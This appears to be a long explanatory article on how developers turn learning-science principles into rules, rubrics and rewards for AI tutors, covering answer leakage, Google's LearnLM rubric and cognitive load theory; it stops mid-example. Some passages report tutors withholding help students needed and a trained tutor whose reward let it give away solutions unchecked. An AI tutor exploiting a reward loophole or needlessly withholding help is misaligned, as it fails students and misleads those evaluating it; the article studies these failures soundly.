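# Turning teaching principles into training targets for AI tutors

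## Why a chatbot is not a tutor by default

An AI tutor is a language model set up to help a person learn through dialogue, not only to answer questions. Most AI tutors run on the same models as general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Those chatbots are good at producing answers, which is what most of their users want. But a teacher often helps a student more by asking a question, giving a small hint or waiting than by supplying the answer. Researchers and companies therefore try to turn findings from learning science (the study of how people learn and what teaching helps them) into material a model can follow or train on, such as written rules, example conversations and teachers' ratings.

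Suppose a student has to solve 4(x − 3) = 20, writes 4x − 3 = 20 as the next line, and asks for help. The student has multiplied the x by 4 and forgotten the 3. An ordinary chatbot tends to reply along these lines:

> You need to multiply both terms in the brackets by 4, which gives 4x − 12 = 20. Add 12 to both sides to get 4x = 32, then divide by 4. The answer is x = 8.

A tutor might write this instead:

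> Getting rid of the brackets is a sensible way to start. Look again at the 4 in front of them. What does it multiply?

Neither reply comes from a real transcript. The chatbot's reply is correct and clear, but it leaves the student nothing to do except copy it. The tutor's reply only tells the student where to look. If the student sees that the 4 multiplies everything in the brackets, they still have to do the remaining algebra. If the student answers "the x", the tutor learns something about the misunderstanding that a full solution would have hidden. However, the question requires another exchange, and some students will give up or go elsewhere.

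In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) classified 14,637 replies that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave to 203 students working on programming assignments in an American university's introductory AI course. The model's only instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." About 55% of the replies contained a complete solution to the task, and another 40% explained an approach that the student still had to apply. Another 2% asked the student to reason or try something. Only 43 replies, or 0.3%, were hints, meaning they pointed to a relevant concept or the location of an error without solving anything.

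A language model did the sorting, and it agreed with human labels only about 75% of the time. Most of its errors were full solutions labelled as explanations, so the true share of full solutions is probably higher than 55%. Students with an assignment due also ask for code, and replies to requests to write something gave the most complete help, averaging 3.72 on a scale from 0 (no real help) to 4 (full solution). But replies to conceptual questions averaged nearly as high, at 3.38.

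GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and some newer models are much less likely to give away the answer when asked to act as tutors. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) ran a range of models through simulated tutoring dialogues on 494 maths problems, with a small language model playing the student. Under the same plain prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave away the solution in 5% of dialogues and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 7%, while the open model Qwen3-14B did so in 98%. This failure is usually called answer leakage, which means that the tutor gives the solution when it was meant not to, either outright or by leaving only a trivial step.

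Measured leakage rates depend heavily on the test set-up and the model used as judge. The older model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leaked in 93% of those dialogues, but in only 29% of the ones that *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) had simulated a year earlier with a different set-up and judge. Comparisons within one test are therefore safer than the absolute figures. Withholding the answer is also only part of tutoring. On a separate set of dialogues based on real tutoring transcripts, Macina and colleagues scored three Gemini and Claude models between 0.31 and 0.48 out of 1 for rigour, roughly how far a tutor pushes the student to do and justify the thinking. The same three models scored between 0.79 and 0.92 when the prompt included the scoring criteria, which suggests that the strongest models can do much of this but mostly don't unless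 asked.

### Why models answer

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Macina and colleagues argue that this collection is heavily skewed towards questions followed by answers. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) add that high-quality teaching is practically missing from internet text. Their paper, *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, is the first report from LearnLM, Google's project to adapt its Gemini models for teaching. Their claim seems right, because answer keys and homework forums give the problem and then the solution, and hardly anyone writes down the conversation in which a teacher helps a pupil find it.

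Later in training, developers show people alternative replies to the same message, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the preferred replies. A rater comparing the two replies above would see the student's line of algebra, one reply that solves the problem, and one that asks a question. The question's value depends on what the student writes next, which the rater never sees. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this way of rating is why chatbots seldom ask what a user means.

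They also tried a remedy on ambiguous factual questions, including one that depended on which game "football" meant. They let each conversation run for one more exchange, then judged the opening reply by whether each simulated user ended up with the answer they wanted. Three small models trained on those judgements scored 4 to 5% better than models trained on ordinary ratings at matching the answers different users had in mind. The result shows that rating a reply by what happens later in the conversation can change what a model does. It doesn't prove that rating replies without looking ahead caused the original habit. It also applies only partly to tutoring, because a clarifying question helps users get what they asked for, while a tutor's question may delay it.

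Students also contribute to the problem. Jurenka and colleagues point out that human tutors can rely on social norms. A pupil sitting across from a teacher will usually put up with a question, but feels free to demand the answer from a chatbot or close the window.

### Performance, learning and the assistance dilemma

A student who copies x = 8 gets the homework mark, but the mark may be poor evidence that the student can solve the next equation with brackets in it. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a person can do during or right after practice, from learning, which is lasting change that shows up later and in new situations. The review *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) collects evidence that one can change without the other, and that they can even move in opposite directions.

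*The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning* (Rohrer and Taylor, 2007) reports an experiment in which students learned to find the volumes of four differently shaped solids. Some practised one shape at a time, and others worked through the same kinds of problem in mixed order. The students who took one shape at a time solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group did much better on a test a week later, so judging the two methods by the practice session would have favoured the worse one.

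Soderstrom and Bjork describe research in which people took smooth practice as a sign that they were learning and came to prefer the less effective conditions. Student satisfaction and the number of problems students finish with the chat open are therefore poor training targets for a tutor, since both can rise while learning falls. A better measure is learning gain, or how much better a student does on an unassisted test after tutoring than before. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial with high-school maths students in which an unrestricted chatbot lowered learning.

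None of this makes withholding help good in itself. In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named the problem of deciding how much help to give the "assistance dilemma". As Macina and colleagues put it, a student with too little help struggles, and a student with too much learns nothing because the tutor did the work. The right amount also differs between students who write the same wrong line. If a student slipped, "check your brackets" may be enough. But a student who has never expanded a bracket cannot answer "What does it multiply?", and rephrasing the question won't help. That student needs an explanation, perhaps a complete solution to a similar equation.

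Koedinger and Aleven studied the dilemma in intelligent tutoring systems, an older kind of software. These programs usually ran on hand-written rules that set out the exercises, the responses to errors and, in many cases, a fixed sequence of hints. Jurenka and colleagues cite an estimate of 200 to 300 hours of development for each hour of tutoring, and note that the programs could not hold an open conversation. Reviews that pool many studies often find moderate to large benefits, but the results of individual studies range from large effects to almost none. A language model can discuss nearly any equation in nearly any words, but it lacks the older programs' guarantee that the hint comes before the answer.

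In trials of either kind of tutor, researchers often report the effect size in standard deviations, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. An effect of 0.2 would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. An "intent to treat" analysis compares everyone who was offered the tutor with everyone who was not, whether or not they used it, so it measures the effect of a school offering the tutor.

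### How developers change a model's behaviour

The easiest way to change the default is with a system instruction, which leaves the model itself unchanged. A system instruction is text that a developer or teacher supplies before the student's first message, such as "Do not state the solution. Ask one question at a time." *LearnLM* (LearnLM Team, Google, 2024) explains that this text is designed to take precedence over anything the student writes later. It is one kind of behaviour specification, a written statement of what the tutor should and should not do.

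Other methods change the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on example dialogues, which it learns to imitate. For the algebra student, these would be conversations in which a tutor asks about the 4, waits for an answer, and responds to it. Good examples take a long time to write.

Preference ratings take people less effort, because choosing the better of two replies is easier than writing a perfect one. Teachers might compare the two replies to 4x − 3 = 20 and pick the one with the question. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies by predicting which ones the raters would favour. It can then score far more replies than any group of teachers could read.

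Reinforcement learning uses such scores by having the model try out replies and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, can come from a reward model, a simulated student or an LLM judge. A simulated student is a language model that plays the learner and takes a test after the conversation. An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's output against stated criteria, such as whether the tutor revealed the solution. Researchers also use LLM judges to test finished tutors, and often give the judge a rubric, which is a list of statements about the tutor's behaviour, each rated separately.

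A training target is anything a model's behaviour is optimised towards, such as example dialogues, preference ratings, rubric scores or rewards. Training on these targets does not inherently favour giving answers. Ratings that reward finished solutions will lead a model to produce more of them, but it should ask more questions if the ratings reward well-chosen questions instead.

### From principle to learning

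Using learning science to help a student learn more takes several steps, any of which can fail even if the others succeed. The process begins with a principle, for example that students learn more from what they produce than from what they read. Someone has to translate that principle into observable behaviour, such as the tutor asking for the next line of algebra before showing it. Developers then put that behaviour into a specification or training data and train a model. Finally, a student uses the model, well or badly, and may or may not learn.

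A designer has to decide which teaching principle applies to a particular student and equation, often without direct evidence. Jurenka and colleagues mention a synthesis that drew thirty instructional principles from only nine sources, and they note that most of the underlying studies involved small groups of similar learners in narrow settings. Good teaching behaviour can also be easy to recognise but hard to write down. In 2024, the same team could get a model to ask for a student's grade level and adjust its vocabulary, but found most teaching too subtle to put into instructions. Models have since become better at following instructions.

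Training can go wrong even with a sensible target. Macina and colleagues rewarded a small model for how well a simulated student did on a new problem, with the tutor's words hidden from the student during the test. The tutor gave away solutions in 61% of dialogues without a separate check against doing so and in 31% with the check, while the simulated student's gain was practically the same. Without the check, giving away solutions did not lower the reward, so training did not discourage it. The 27-billion-parameter version of the tutor, trained with the check, completely stopped asking the student to work independently. Each practice dialogue covered only one problem, so the reward did not capture the benefit of letting the student work alone.

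Real students are less cooperative than simulated ones. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) examines how real students used chatbots that offered scaffolding, which is support that lets students do what they cannot yet do alone. The students took up this support far less often than the standard tests of AI tutors assume. A good question achieves little if the student replies "just tell me".

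The last step, from use to learning, is the hardest to observe. Lee and colleagues checked whether the directness of the replies students had received helped predict their scores on three exams taken without the chatbot. After they accounted for earlier results and how students used the chat, directness explained only one or two percentage points more of the variation in scores, which could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that directness doesn't matter, because nearly all the replies were explanations or full solutions, so directness varied little. Lee and colleagues recommend asking separately whether a new tutor design changes the help students receive and whether that change improves learning.

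## From a teaching principle to a behaviour that can be checked

Google's LearnLM team has published how it turned principles such as "encourage active learning" into behaviour that a rater can check. The team began with students and teachers, and by the end of 2024 it had a list of statements that experts could use to score a tutor.

### From workshops to rules

Jurenka and colleagues held two workshops in the UK, one for 60 learners, mostly university students, and one for 34 educators, mostly high-school teachers of science, technology or maths. In small groups, participants talked about their own education, then imagined a learner in difficulty and how AI might help or make matters worse. The learners talked about cognitive overload, poor time management and losing interest in material that seemed irrelevant. The educators worried about cheating and about "wall-of-text" replies that ignored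 a student's level.

The workshops mainly identified problems, and the rules for a tutor came from smaller studies. In one, three adults took an online Python course while members of the team posed as an AI tutor over chat. The team also interviewed six teachers and academics who work on AI and learning, and drew a short list of rules from the interviews. A tutor should not give away solutions too early, should ask questions to find out what the learner understands, and should explain things step by step. It should also be encouraging and check in with learners who are struggling. The Python learners wanted much the same, and said they felt proud of doing things themselves.

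In a separate project, the team built a chatbot with Daniel Shiffman, who teaches programming at New York University. The principles from that project again included not just giving away the answers, along with a new one, that the tutor should see what the student sees, including code and error messages. Everyone the team worked with closely therefore supported the rule about answers, but they were a small group, and several were programmers.

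Asking experts also has limits. Koedinger, writing for the OECD, cites an estimate that experts are aware of only about 30% of what they know. He is discussing expertise in school subjects, but skill in teaching is probably similar. A good teacher may know when to stop asking questions and start explaining, without being able to state the rule.

### Five principles and 29 statements

The team combined what it had heard with a review of research and settled on five principles:

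- **Inspire active learning:** students should discuss, practise and create, not only read or listen.
- **Manage cognitive load:** the tutor should structure information and break it up so that it does not overwhelm working memory, the small amount a person can hold in mind at once.
- **Deepen metacognition:** students should learn to think about their own thinking.
- **Stimulate curiosity:** the tutor should motivate students to keep learning.
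- **Adapt to the learner:** the tutor should find out what students know and want, and plan from there.

Teachers then helped the team turn each principle into statements about a tutor's behaviour. The first version had 27 statements. By December 2024, *LearnLM* had 29. One addition covers the length of the tutor's replies, which had been a complaint in the workshops. The other came from splitting a statement that made raters judge both whether the feedback was constructive and whether the tutor acknowledged what the student had got right.

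To use the list, one educator plays a student and talks to the tutor for at least ten messages. Other experts read the transcript and rate each statement on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They can mark a statement as not applicable, but have to explain why.

The table shows scores for the two replies to the student who wrote 4x − 3 = 20, using one statement from each principle. The chatbot's reply gives the student the full solution, while the tutor's reply leaves the student to look again at the 4 and work out what it multiplies. The scores are made up for illustration, and 7 means "strongly agree".

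| Principle (number of statements) | Statement | Chatbot | Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load (9) | "The tutor's responses are clear and easy to follow." | 7 | 6 |
| Active learning (4) | "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly." | 1 | 7 |
| Metacognition (4) | "The tutor guides the student to discover their own mistakes." | 1 | 6 |
| Curiosity (3) | "The tutor delivers feedback (whether positive or negative) in an encouraging way." | 3 | 6 |
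| Adaptivity (5) | "The tutor does not withhold information unproductively." | 7 | 6 or 2 |

The tutor scores 6 rather than 7 for guiding the student to the mistake because it points to where the mistake is. It scores 6 for withholding information if the student only slipped, but 2 if the student has never learned to expand a bracket.

The remaining four statements cover the whole conversation: whether the tutor was accurate, expressed uncertainty when it should, answered reasonable questions, and was as good as a very good human tutor. Nine of the 29 statements concern cognitive load, so a simple average would count presentation more than twice as heavily as active learning, and the chatbot's tidy solution would score higher than it should. The LearnLM team avoided this by reporting a separate average for each principle.

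The list has kept changing. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), a comparison of five models, cut it to 25 statements under the same five principles. An undated abstract on the MIT Media Lab website, for a talk by two Google employees, gives "preparing students for the future" as one of Google's principles. A rater probably could not judge that from one conversation.

### What the statements leave out

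The principles are about what happens in the student's mind, but the statements describe only what the tutor writes. A tutor may earn the same mark for asking an excellent question whether the student replies "idk", makes a lucky guess, or copies an answer from another chatbot.

A change in wording shows the difference. In the first version, raters judged the statement "The tutor makes the student think by asking questions where appropriate." In the December version, this became "The tutor asks questions to encourage the student to think." Raters can judge the newer statement more easily from a transcript, but it can be true even if the student doesn't think at all. The change was probably sensible, because the "student" in these transcripts was an educator playing a part, so there was no real learning to observe. The LearnLM team left open whether high scores go with more learning.

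The label on a group of statements can also be broader than what the statements cover. Of the three under "curiosity", one is about stimulating interest, one about responding well to frustration, and one about giving encouraging feedback, so a tutor could score well on curiosity mostly by being kind. The first version put the same three under "motivation", which fits them better.

Raters also struggled to agree on anything that required guessing the student's state of mind. In an earlier study, Jurenka and colleagues had at least three experts rate individual tutor messages, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was about 0.66 on whether a message explained a concept clearly. On whether it kept the student actively participating, agreement was 0.66 for Google's tutor and 0.55 for an ordinary Gemini model with a tutoring prompt.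 But agreement was close to zero on whether the message inspired interest, responded to the student's motivation, or identified the student's goal or prior knowledge. This kind of measure can also be low when nearly every message gets the same rating, so the raters weren't necessarily guessing. Even so, those ratings would give a developer very little useful information for training a model.

### Metacognition as a target

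Metacognition includes noticing that you don't understand something, checking an answer, and changing your method when it isn't working. Jurenka and colleagues include it because it helps learners use a skill outside the setting where they learned it.

The student who expands 4(x − 3) = 20 as 4x − 3 = 20 will get x = 5.75. A student in the habit of checking would put 5.75 back into 4(x − 3), get 11 instead of 20, and look for the mistake. Checking is hard to observe because it can happen silently, and it is easy to imitate. A student who replies "oh, it should be 12" may have reread the whole line, or may have guessed from the tutor's hint that something was wrong with the 3.

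The LearnLM team's four statements under metacognition are that the tutor guides students to discover their own mistakes, gives clear and constructive feedback, acknowledges what is correct, and communicates a plan for the conversation. Only the first clearly requires the student to do any checking. When the tutor gives feedback or sets out a plan, it does the checking and planning itself, which may show the student how to do them but may also mean the student doesn't have to. None of the four has the tutor ask students how sure they are or how they could test their answer.

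The team's automated test, reported in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, was narrower still. It covered "mistake identification", which the paper describes as a common way for tutors to deepen metacognition. Models replied to students in maths chats from Khan Academy, a non-profit provider of online lessons, and passed if they noticed a mistake or accepted correct work. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the five models, was right 87.4% of the time overall, but only 80.1% when the student's answer was wrong. A tutor needs this ability because it can't guide a student to an error it has missed. But both replies to the algebra student would pass, because both treat the line as wrong. The test doesn't measure whether students learn to check their own work.

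A more direct test would be to ask students how confident they are in an answer before telling them whether it is right. If the tutoring deepens metacognition, their confidence should match their accuracy better after several sessions. Running those sessions with real students would be much slower and more expensive than scoring transcripts.

### Statements that pull against each other

Suppose the algebra student answers the tutor's question with "I don't know, can you just tell me?" Under the rubric, the tutor should not give away answers too quickly, withhold information unproductively, or refuse to answer a reasonable question. If the tutor expands the bracket for the student, a strict rater could mark it down for giving away the answer. If it asks another question, the rater could mark it down for withholding information and refusing a reasonable request.

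Qualifiers such as "too quickly", "unproductively" and "reasonable" keep the statements from strictly contradicting each other. But they leave the rater to decide how much help was right, which is the assistance dilemma again. The word "appropriate" leaves the same decision to the rater in five of the 29 statements. Raters can't look up the answer. Lee and Anderson (2013), in *Student Learning*, describe the argument over how much guidance students need as seemingly unending.

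This conflict affected how the team built its tutor. Early versions asked so many unnecessary questions that they slowed and frustrated users, so the team steered later versions away from holding back answers. As a result, the tutor's ratings improved for not asking too many questions but fell for not giving answers away too quickly. Jurenka and colleagues call the two "naturally opposed". Even so, an educator who played students for *LearnLM* later that year found the new model too reluctant to give answers when the student clearly needed them.

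The team's automated checks could also conflict with its human ratings. Jurenka and colleagues used an LLM judge to decide whether a tutor had revealed the answer, and instructed the judge to count confirming a correct answer as revealing it. If the algebra student wrote "so it's 4x − 12?" and the tutor replied "Yes, exactly", the human raters would have credited the tutor for acknowledging a correct response, but the judge would have failed the reply. A model trained only to satisfy that judge might learn never to tell students they are right.

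### Is there a best way to teach?

Jurenka and colleagues argue that no universal best pedagogy has been established. They point partly to the long list of principles and the narrow studies mentioned earlier, and add that most of those studies took place in rich Western countries. If they are right, research offers no single best method to replace words like "appropriate". Even an agreed principle leaves choices open, such as how long to wait between practice sessions or how many examples to give for each question.

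There are also far too many combinations of teaching choices to test. Thirty yes-or-no choices give about a billion ways to teach, and thirty with three options each give about 206 trillion. Carnegie Mellon University quotes Koedinger as saying there are "trillions of possible ways to teach."

The argument from large numbers depends on the best method changing with the learner and the material, and there is good reason to think it does. If each principle helped by a fixed amount whatever else the tutor did, researchers could test all thirty separately and combine the ones that worked. Koedinger, Rau and McLaughlin (2023), in *Different Goals Imply Different Methods*, argue that memorising a fact, picking up a skill and making sense of a general principle involve different learning processes and so call for different teaching. A student might learn the formula for the area of a circle by repeatedly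 recalling it, learn to expand brackets by working through varied examples, and come to see why the 4 in 4(x + 2) multiplies both terms through an explanation or a diagram. A tutor that always asked questions, or always explained, would be using the wrong method for some of these.

Other researchers reply that a core of findings is well supported even if particular techniques sometimes fail. Karpicke and O'Day accept that some learning strategies don't always produce the expected effects, but maintain that the same basic principles of learning and memory apply in those cases too. *No Simple Solutions to Complex Problems* includes in this core that students have to attend to the essential structure of what they are learning, connect it with what they already know, and return to it over time if the learning is to last. The paper argues that these principles can guide educational decisions but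 not prescribe them. It supports using the science of learning to write guidelines for educational technology, but warns against treating any one strategy as right for everyone.

The well-supported findings about teaching are enough to reject some designs, such as a tutor that solves every problem on request, but not enough to choose a tutor's next message. Retrieval practice, which means recalling something from memory instead of rereading it, is among the best-known techniques. Yet the Chartered College of Teaching's *What we don't yet know about cognitive science in the classroom* lists many decisions that teachers using it still have to make, including what students should recall, when, and how to adjust for their ability.

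Classroom evidence is also thinner than laboratory evidence. The British education magazine Tes reported on a review by the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds teaching research. The reviewers pointed out that interleaving, the mixed practice that helped Rohrer and Taylor's students, had been tested in only one school subject, mathematics. An AI tutor that used it to teach history or French would be going beyond that evidence.

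### Who should decide

After talking to schools, companies and other organisations, the LearnLM team concluded that good tutoring differs so much between settings that it is "best left to the developer or teacher to specify." It therefore trained its later model to follow many different teaching instructions instead of one fixed style. Under the rules in its test scenarios, a classroom tutor should follow the teacher's or school's instructions whatever the student says. A tutor for someone studying alone should still try to follow the instructions of the organisation that runs it, but may defer to the learner when the two conflict.

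Teachers have a strong claim to decide how a tutor should behave because they know the class, the syllabus and the purpose of the homework. But their instructions can conflict with a general rubric. In one of the LearnLM team's scenarios for medical students, the tutor was told to repeat key information many times, even if that felt redundant. A tutor that obeyed could lose marks on the rubric statement "avoids repeating information unnecessarily." The score alone can't show whether the teacher is wrong about repetition or the rubric is wrong for this class.

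Learners know their own goals, and an adult who needs a quick answer for work has good reason to refuse a string of questions. However, students and teachers often judge tutors differently. In the 2025 comparison, educators who played students found Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally good at helping them reach their learning goals, but other experts who read the same conversations preferred Gemini. One educator said of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it a poor tutor. *LearnLM* includes a small study in which real medical students had no clear preference between the new model and the one it came from. Nine doctors who teach medicine read the conversations and consistently preferred the new one. A developer's choice of raters therefore matters, but we can't tell from these results whether the experts were right, because nobody tested what the students had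 learned.

Developers can't leave the whole decision to teachers and learners. Google's *Evidence-Based Exemplar*, a short account of how the company designs for learning, promises both sound pedagogy and a model that adapts to teachers' and learners' instructions. Those aims conflict whenever someone asks for teaching that is bad by Google's principles. Many students also use a chatbot at home without any instructions from a teacher, so the developer's default determines how quickly it gives them the answer.

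## Managing cognitive load: length, order and worked examples

Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its presentation place on working memory. Most of the statements about it in Google's rubric concern the presentation of a reply, such as its length and order. Cognitive load theory supports some of this advice, but its best-known finding is that beginners often learn more from reading complete solutions than from solving problems unaided. That finding is hard to reconcile with telling a tutor never to give answers away.

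### The theory

The psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s while studying how people solve problems. Sweller (1998) equates working memory with consciousness. People compensate for working memory's small capacity by storing schemas, remembered patterns that let them recognise a type of problem and the steps it usually needs. A practised student sees 4(x − 3) = 20 as one familiar thing, while a beginner has to work out how the 4, the bracket, the x, the minus sign and the 3 affect each other.

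Without a schema, a beginner compares the current line with the goal and looks for a move that narrows the gap. Sweller's *Cognitive load during problem solving* (1988), as described in Matuschak's notes, argues that this search uses up the capacity needed to learn the pattern. A student can therefore struggle through to x = 8 and still know little about brackets.

Intrinsic load comes from the material and grows with the number of parts a learner has to consider together. Extraneous load comes from the presentation, for instance when an explanation digresses. Many researchers add germane load, the effort a learner puts into understanding. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that extraneous load can crowd out the intrinsic load essential for learning.

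A tutor should therefore cut extraneous load, but not necessarily load as a whole. If it expands the bracket for the student, the load falls because the student skips the step they were meant to learn. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026), a review, cites a 2024 study in which students using language models reported lower load but analysed the material less well. Rewarding a model for low reported load could produce a tutor that does students' work for them.

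### Measuring load

Most researchers measure cognitive load by asking people to rate it. In one questionnaire, students rate whether the topic was "very complex" (intrinsic load), whether the explanations were "very ineffective" (extraneous load), and whether the session "really enhanced my understanding" (germane load). The last item comes close to asking students whether they learned, and Soderstrom and Bjork found that people judge their own learning badly.

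Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* that ratings cannot separate intrinsic from extraneous load. This is plausible, since a student may not know whether a reply's algebra or its wording confused them. In *Difficulty as a Proxy for Measuring Intrinsic Cognitive Load Item* (2025), English learners' ratings of intrinsic load mostly rose and fell with their total load, as you would expect if they couldn't tell the types apart.

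A dual task measures cognitive load without asking learners about it. While working on the main task, the learner also does something simple, such as pressing a key whenever a shape changes colour. Slower presses suggest that the main task leaves less spare capacity. If two groups solve the same equation with different explanations, a difference in how fast they press suggests that the explanations differ in load. But Hou and colleagues note that a dual task isn't available when someone is working alone with a chatbot, so they used ratings.

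### Worked examples and who they help

Sweller and Cooper (1985) ran five experiments on algebra. In the first, more experienced students were better at recalling equations and at telling apart similar-looking equations that needed different methods, which is consistent with skill consisting largely of schemas. In the other four, some students studied worked examples and others solved conventional problems. Studying the examples took much less time, and the students who did so later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. According to Matuschak's notes on *The Use of Worked Examples*, students in the fifth experiment who studied examples took about half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many errors, with study time held equal.

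However, the advantage appeared only on problems with the same structure as the examples. Someone who had studied 3(x − 5) = 12 might do better on 4(x − 3) = 20 but not on 4(x − 3) = 2x + 6.

*Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) reviewed the research that followed and concluded that examples matter most at the start of learning a skill, and that fast, automatic performance needs practice. Layout also affects how well examples work. In one set of geometry experiments, worked examples lost their advantage when students had to match written steps against a separate diagram, a problem psychologists call the split-attention effect. The advantage returned when the researchers wrote the explanations into the diagram.

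Most early studies compared worked examples with solving problems without help, whereas an AI tutor offers hints. Researchers have run the fairer comparison with Cognitive Tutor, an older tutoring program that gives feedback and hints at each step. *The worked-example effect* reports two experiments in which one version of the program added worked examples that gradually left more steps for the student to complete. In the first experiment, students using that version learned about as much as the others in less time. The second experiment replicated the time saving.

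Reed, Corbett and colleagues (2012) had algebra students alternate worked examples with Cognitive Tutor practice. On later tests, these students were no better at constructing equations than students who had solved every problem with the program. The students without examples spent longer on the instructional problems, but made fewer errors and asked for fewer hints during practice. The main advantage of worked examples over good tutoring alone seems to be that they save time.

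*The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviewed evidence that techniques which work very well for beginners can stop helping, or even do harm, once learners know more. A student who already has the schema still has to read the explanation and fit it to what they know, so the help becomes extraneous load. A later meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, described in Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, confirmed that students with little prior knowledge learn more when they get more support. It covered 60 studies, 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants.

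"Expertise" here means knowledge of one narrow task. The algebra student may be an expert at adding 12 to both sides and a beginner at working with brackets, so a tutor can't use the student's age or course to decide how much to explain.

### What the theory asks of a reply

Leaving out irrelevant material follows directly from the theory, because such material adds load without helping the student learn. So does putting steps in order for a beginner, who has no schema to sort them with. Atkinson and colleagues also recommend labelling or separating the parts of a solution to show its structure. Bullet points help if they do this, but otherwise they are a habit of style.

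It is reasonable to infer that a tutor should ask one question at a time, since a student has to hold the other questions in mind while answering the first. Models don't do this reliably. *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (Hahn, Falkenberg and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a conversation in which a student gives a one-line answer and the chatbot replies with four questions.

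The usual advice against repetition applies to explanations, since a third explanation of brackets wastes the working memory of a student who understood the first. But restating the current equation at the start of a reply, as in "You have 4x − 3 = 20", probably makes the reply easier to follow. In a long chat, the original equation, the tutor's hint and the student's latest line may be several screens apart, which splits attention much as the separate geometry diagrams did. For the same reason, cutting an explanation into many short turns can add to extraneous load.

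Cognitive load depends on how many unfamiliar things a learner has to relate to each other, and word count is a poor measure of that, so the case for short replies is also weaker than it looks. For example, "Distribute, then isolate x" is only four words long, but it doesn't help someone who has never expanded a bracket.

### Message length as a proxy

Developers still ask for brevity, perhaps because it is easy to specify and measure. Three of the four example scenarios printed in *LearnLM* include instructions for the tutor to be brief or not to overwhelm the student. One, for a Python course, contains a threat to fire the tutor and three requests for short answers.

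The models in that evaluation still wrote long turns. Across 2,360 conversations, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 130 words a turn, GPT-4o 137, LearnLM 174 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 179. The LearnLM team saw no clear relationship between length and rated quality. Experts preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was built from, although LearnLM wrote about a third more per turn. They preferred it by the widest margin over GPT-4o, which had the second shortest turns.

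The team also sorted a sample of comments from the educators who had played students. The amount of information came up in 19 of 94 comments favouring LearnLM and 20 of 80 favouring another model. One person liked another model for being "more succinct", while someone else praised LearnLM for breaking a complex topic into "more digestible bites". Some educators evidently valued dividing up the content as well as reducing it.

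These results are a good reason not to use word count as a training target. A model rewarded for using fewer words could leave out why the 4 multiplies the 3. But the results don't show that beginners can cope with 174 words at a time, because the models differed in many ways besides length, and the raters had advanced degrees and tutoring experience. The theory implies that people who already have the schemas have trouble noticing what would overload someone without them.

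Another option is to have a model judge how well a tutor manages load. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this as one of eight scores to train a maths tutor, and the tutor's score for managing load rose from 72.3 to 86.9 out of 100. The judge did not measure any student's load, so it may have rewarded replies that only look manageable. The score also leaves little room to separate the strongest models, since GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash got 94.2 and 98.2 with only an instruction to teach by asking questions. *PEARL* also penalised long conversations, which discourages short turns because a tutor needs more of them to give the same explanation.

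### Studies that asked the learners

In *From Cognitive Relief to Affective Engagement* (2025), physics students solved problems with a chatbot, graded hints or a textbook-style page. Students with the chatbot or the hints reported much lower intrinsic and extraneous load than those with the page. Hahn and colleagues, who cite the published version of the study, note that the chatbot had no clear advantage over the hints. Using a chatbot also takes effort, because the student has to phrase a question, type it and decide whether to trust the reply.

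Hahn and colleagues came closer to testing whether dividing an explanation into turns helps. They randomly assigned nine undergraduate teaching groups, with 86 students, to three ways of studying the same electrodynamics problem. Some students read a complete worked example as a PDF. Others went through the same example step by step with a chatbot, which discussed their answers. The rest used the lecture script.

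The chatbot group reported the lowest extraneous load and the highest germane load, but the only statistically significant difference was that the chatbot group reported higher germane load than the script group. The extraneous-load items also correlated poorly with one another. Average test scores rose from 58% to 74% with the chatbot, from 66% to 72% with the PDF and from 59% to 67% with the script, and the differences between these gains could be due to chance. With fewer than 30 students in each group, a modest benefit could easily go undetected. For a later homework problem, 60% of students used only the PDF version of a new example, and nobody from the original chatbot group used only the chatbot.

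Hou and colleagues had 131 adults write three short Python programs, each with a different tutor. One tutor answered or wrote code on request, one only asked questions, and one gave more help when the learner was stuck and less when they recovered. Learners rated the task as almost equally complex with all three tutors (3.30, 3.29 and 3.36 out of 5), but they reported less frustration and less effort with the tutor that answered (2.98 for effort, against 3.34 and 3.44). The complexity item referred to "this task itself", so it may have measured how complex the program was rather than any effect of the tutor.

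Cognitive load can also fall when the student teaches the chatbot. In *Exploring the Impact of an LLM-Powered Teachable Agent on Learning Gains* (2025), 16 students who taught music analysis to a chatbot rated their overall load at 2.82, compared with 3.43 in a control group. The two groups' ratings of the material's difficulty did not differ significantly. None of these studies shows that a tutor trained to manage load produces more learning.

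### A full solution without the answer

For a student who has never expanded a bracket, the theory favours showing a complete solution. A rule against giving answers forbids that for 4(x − 3) = 20, but the tutor can solve a different equation with the same structure:

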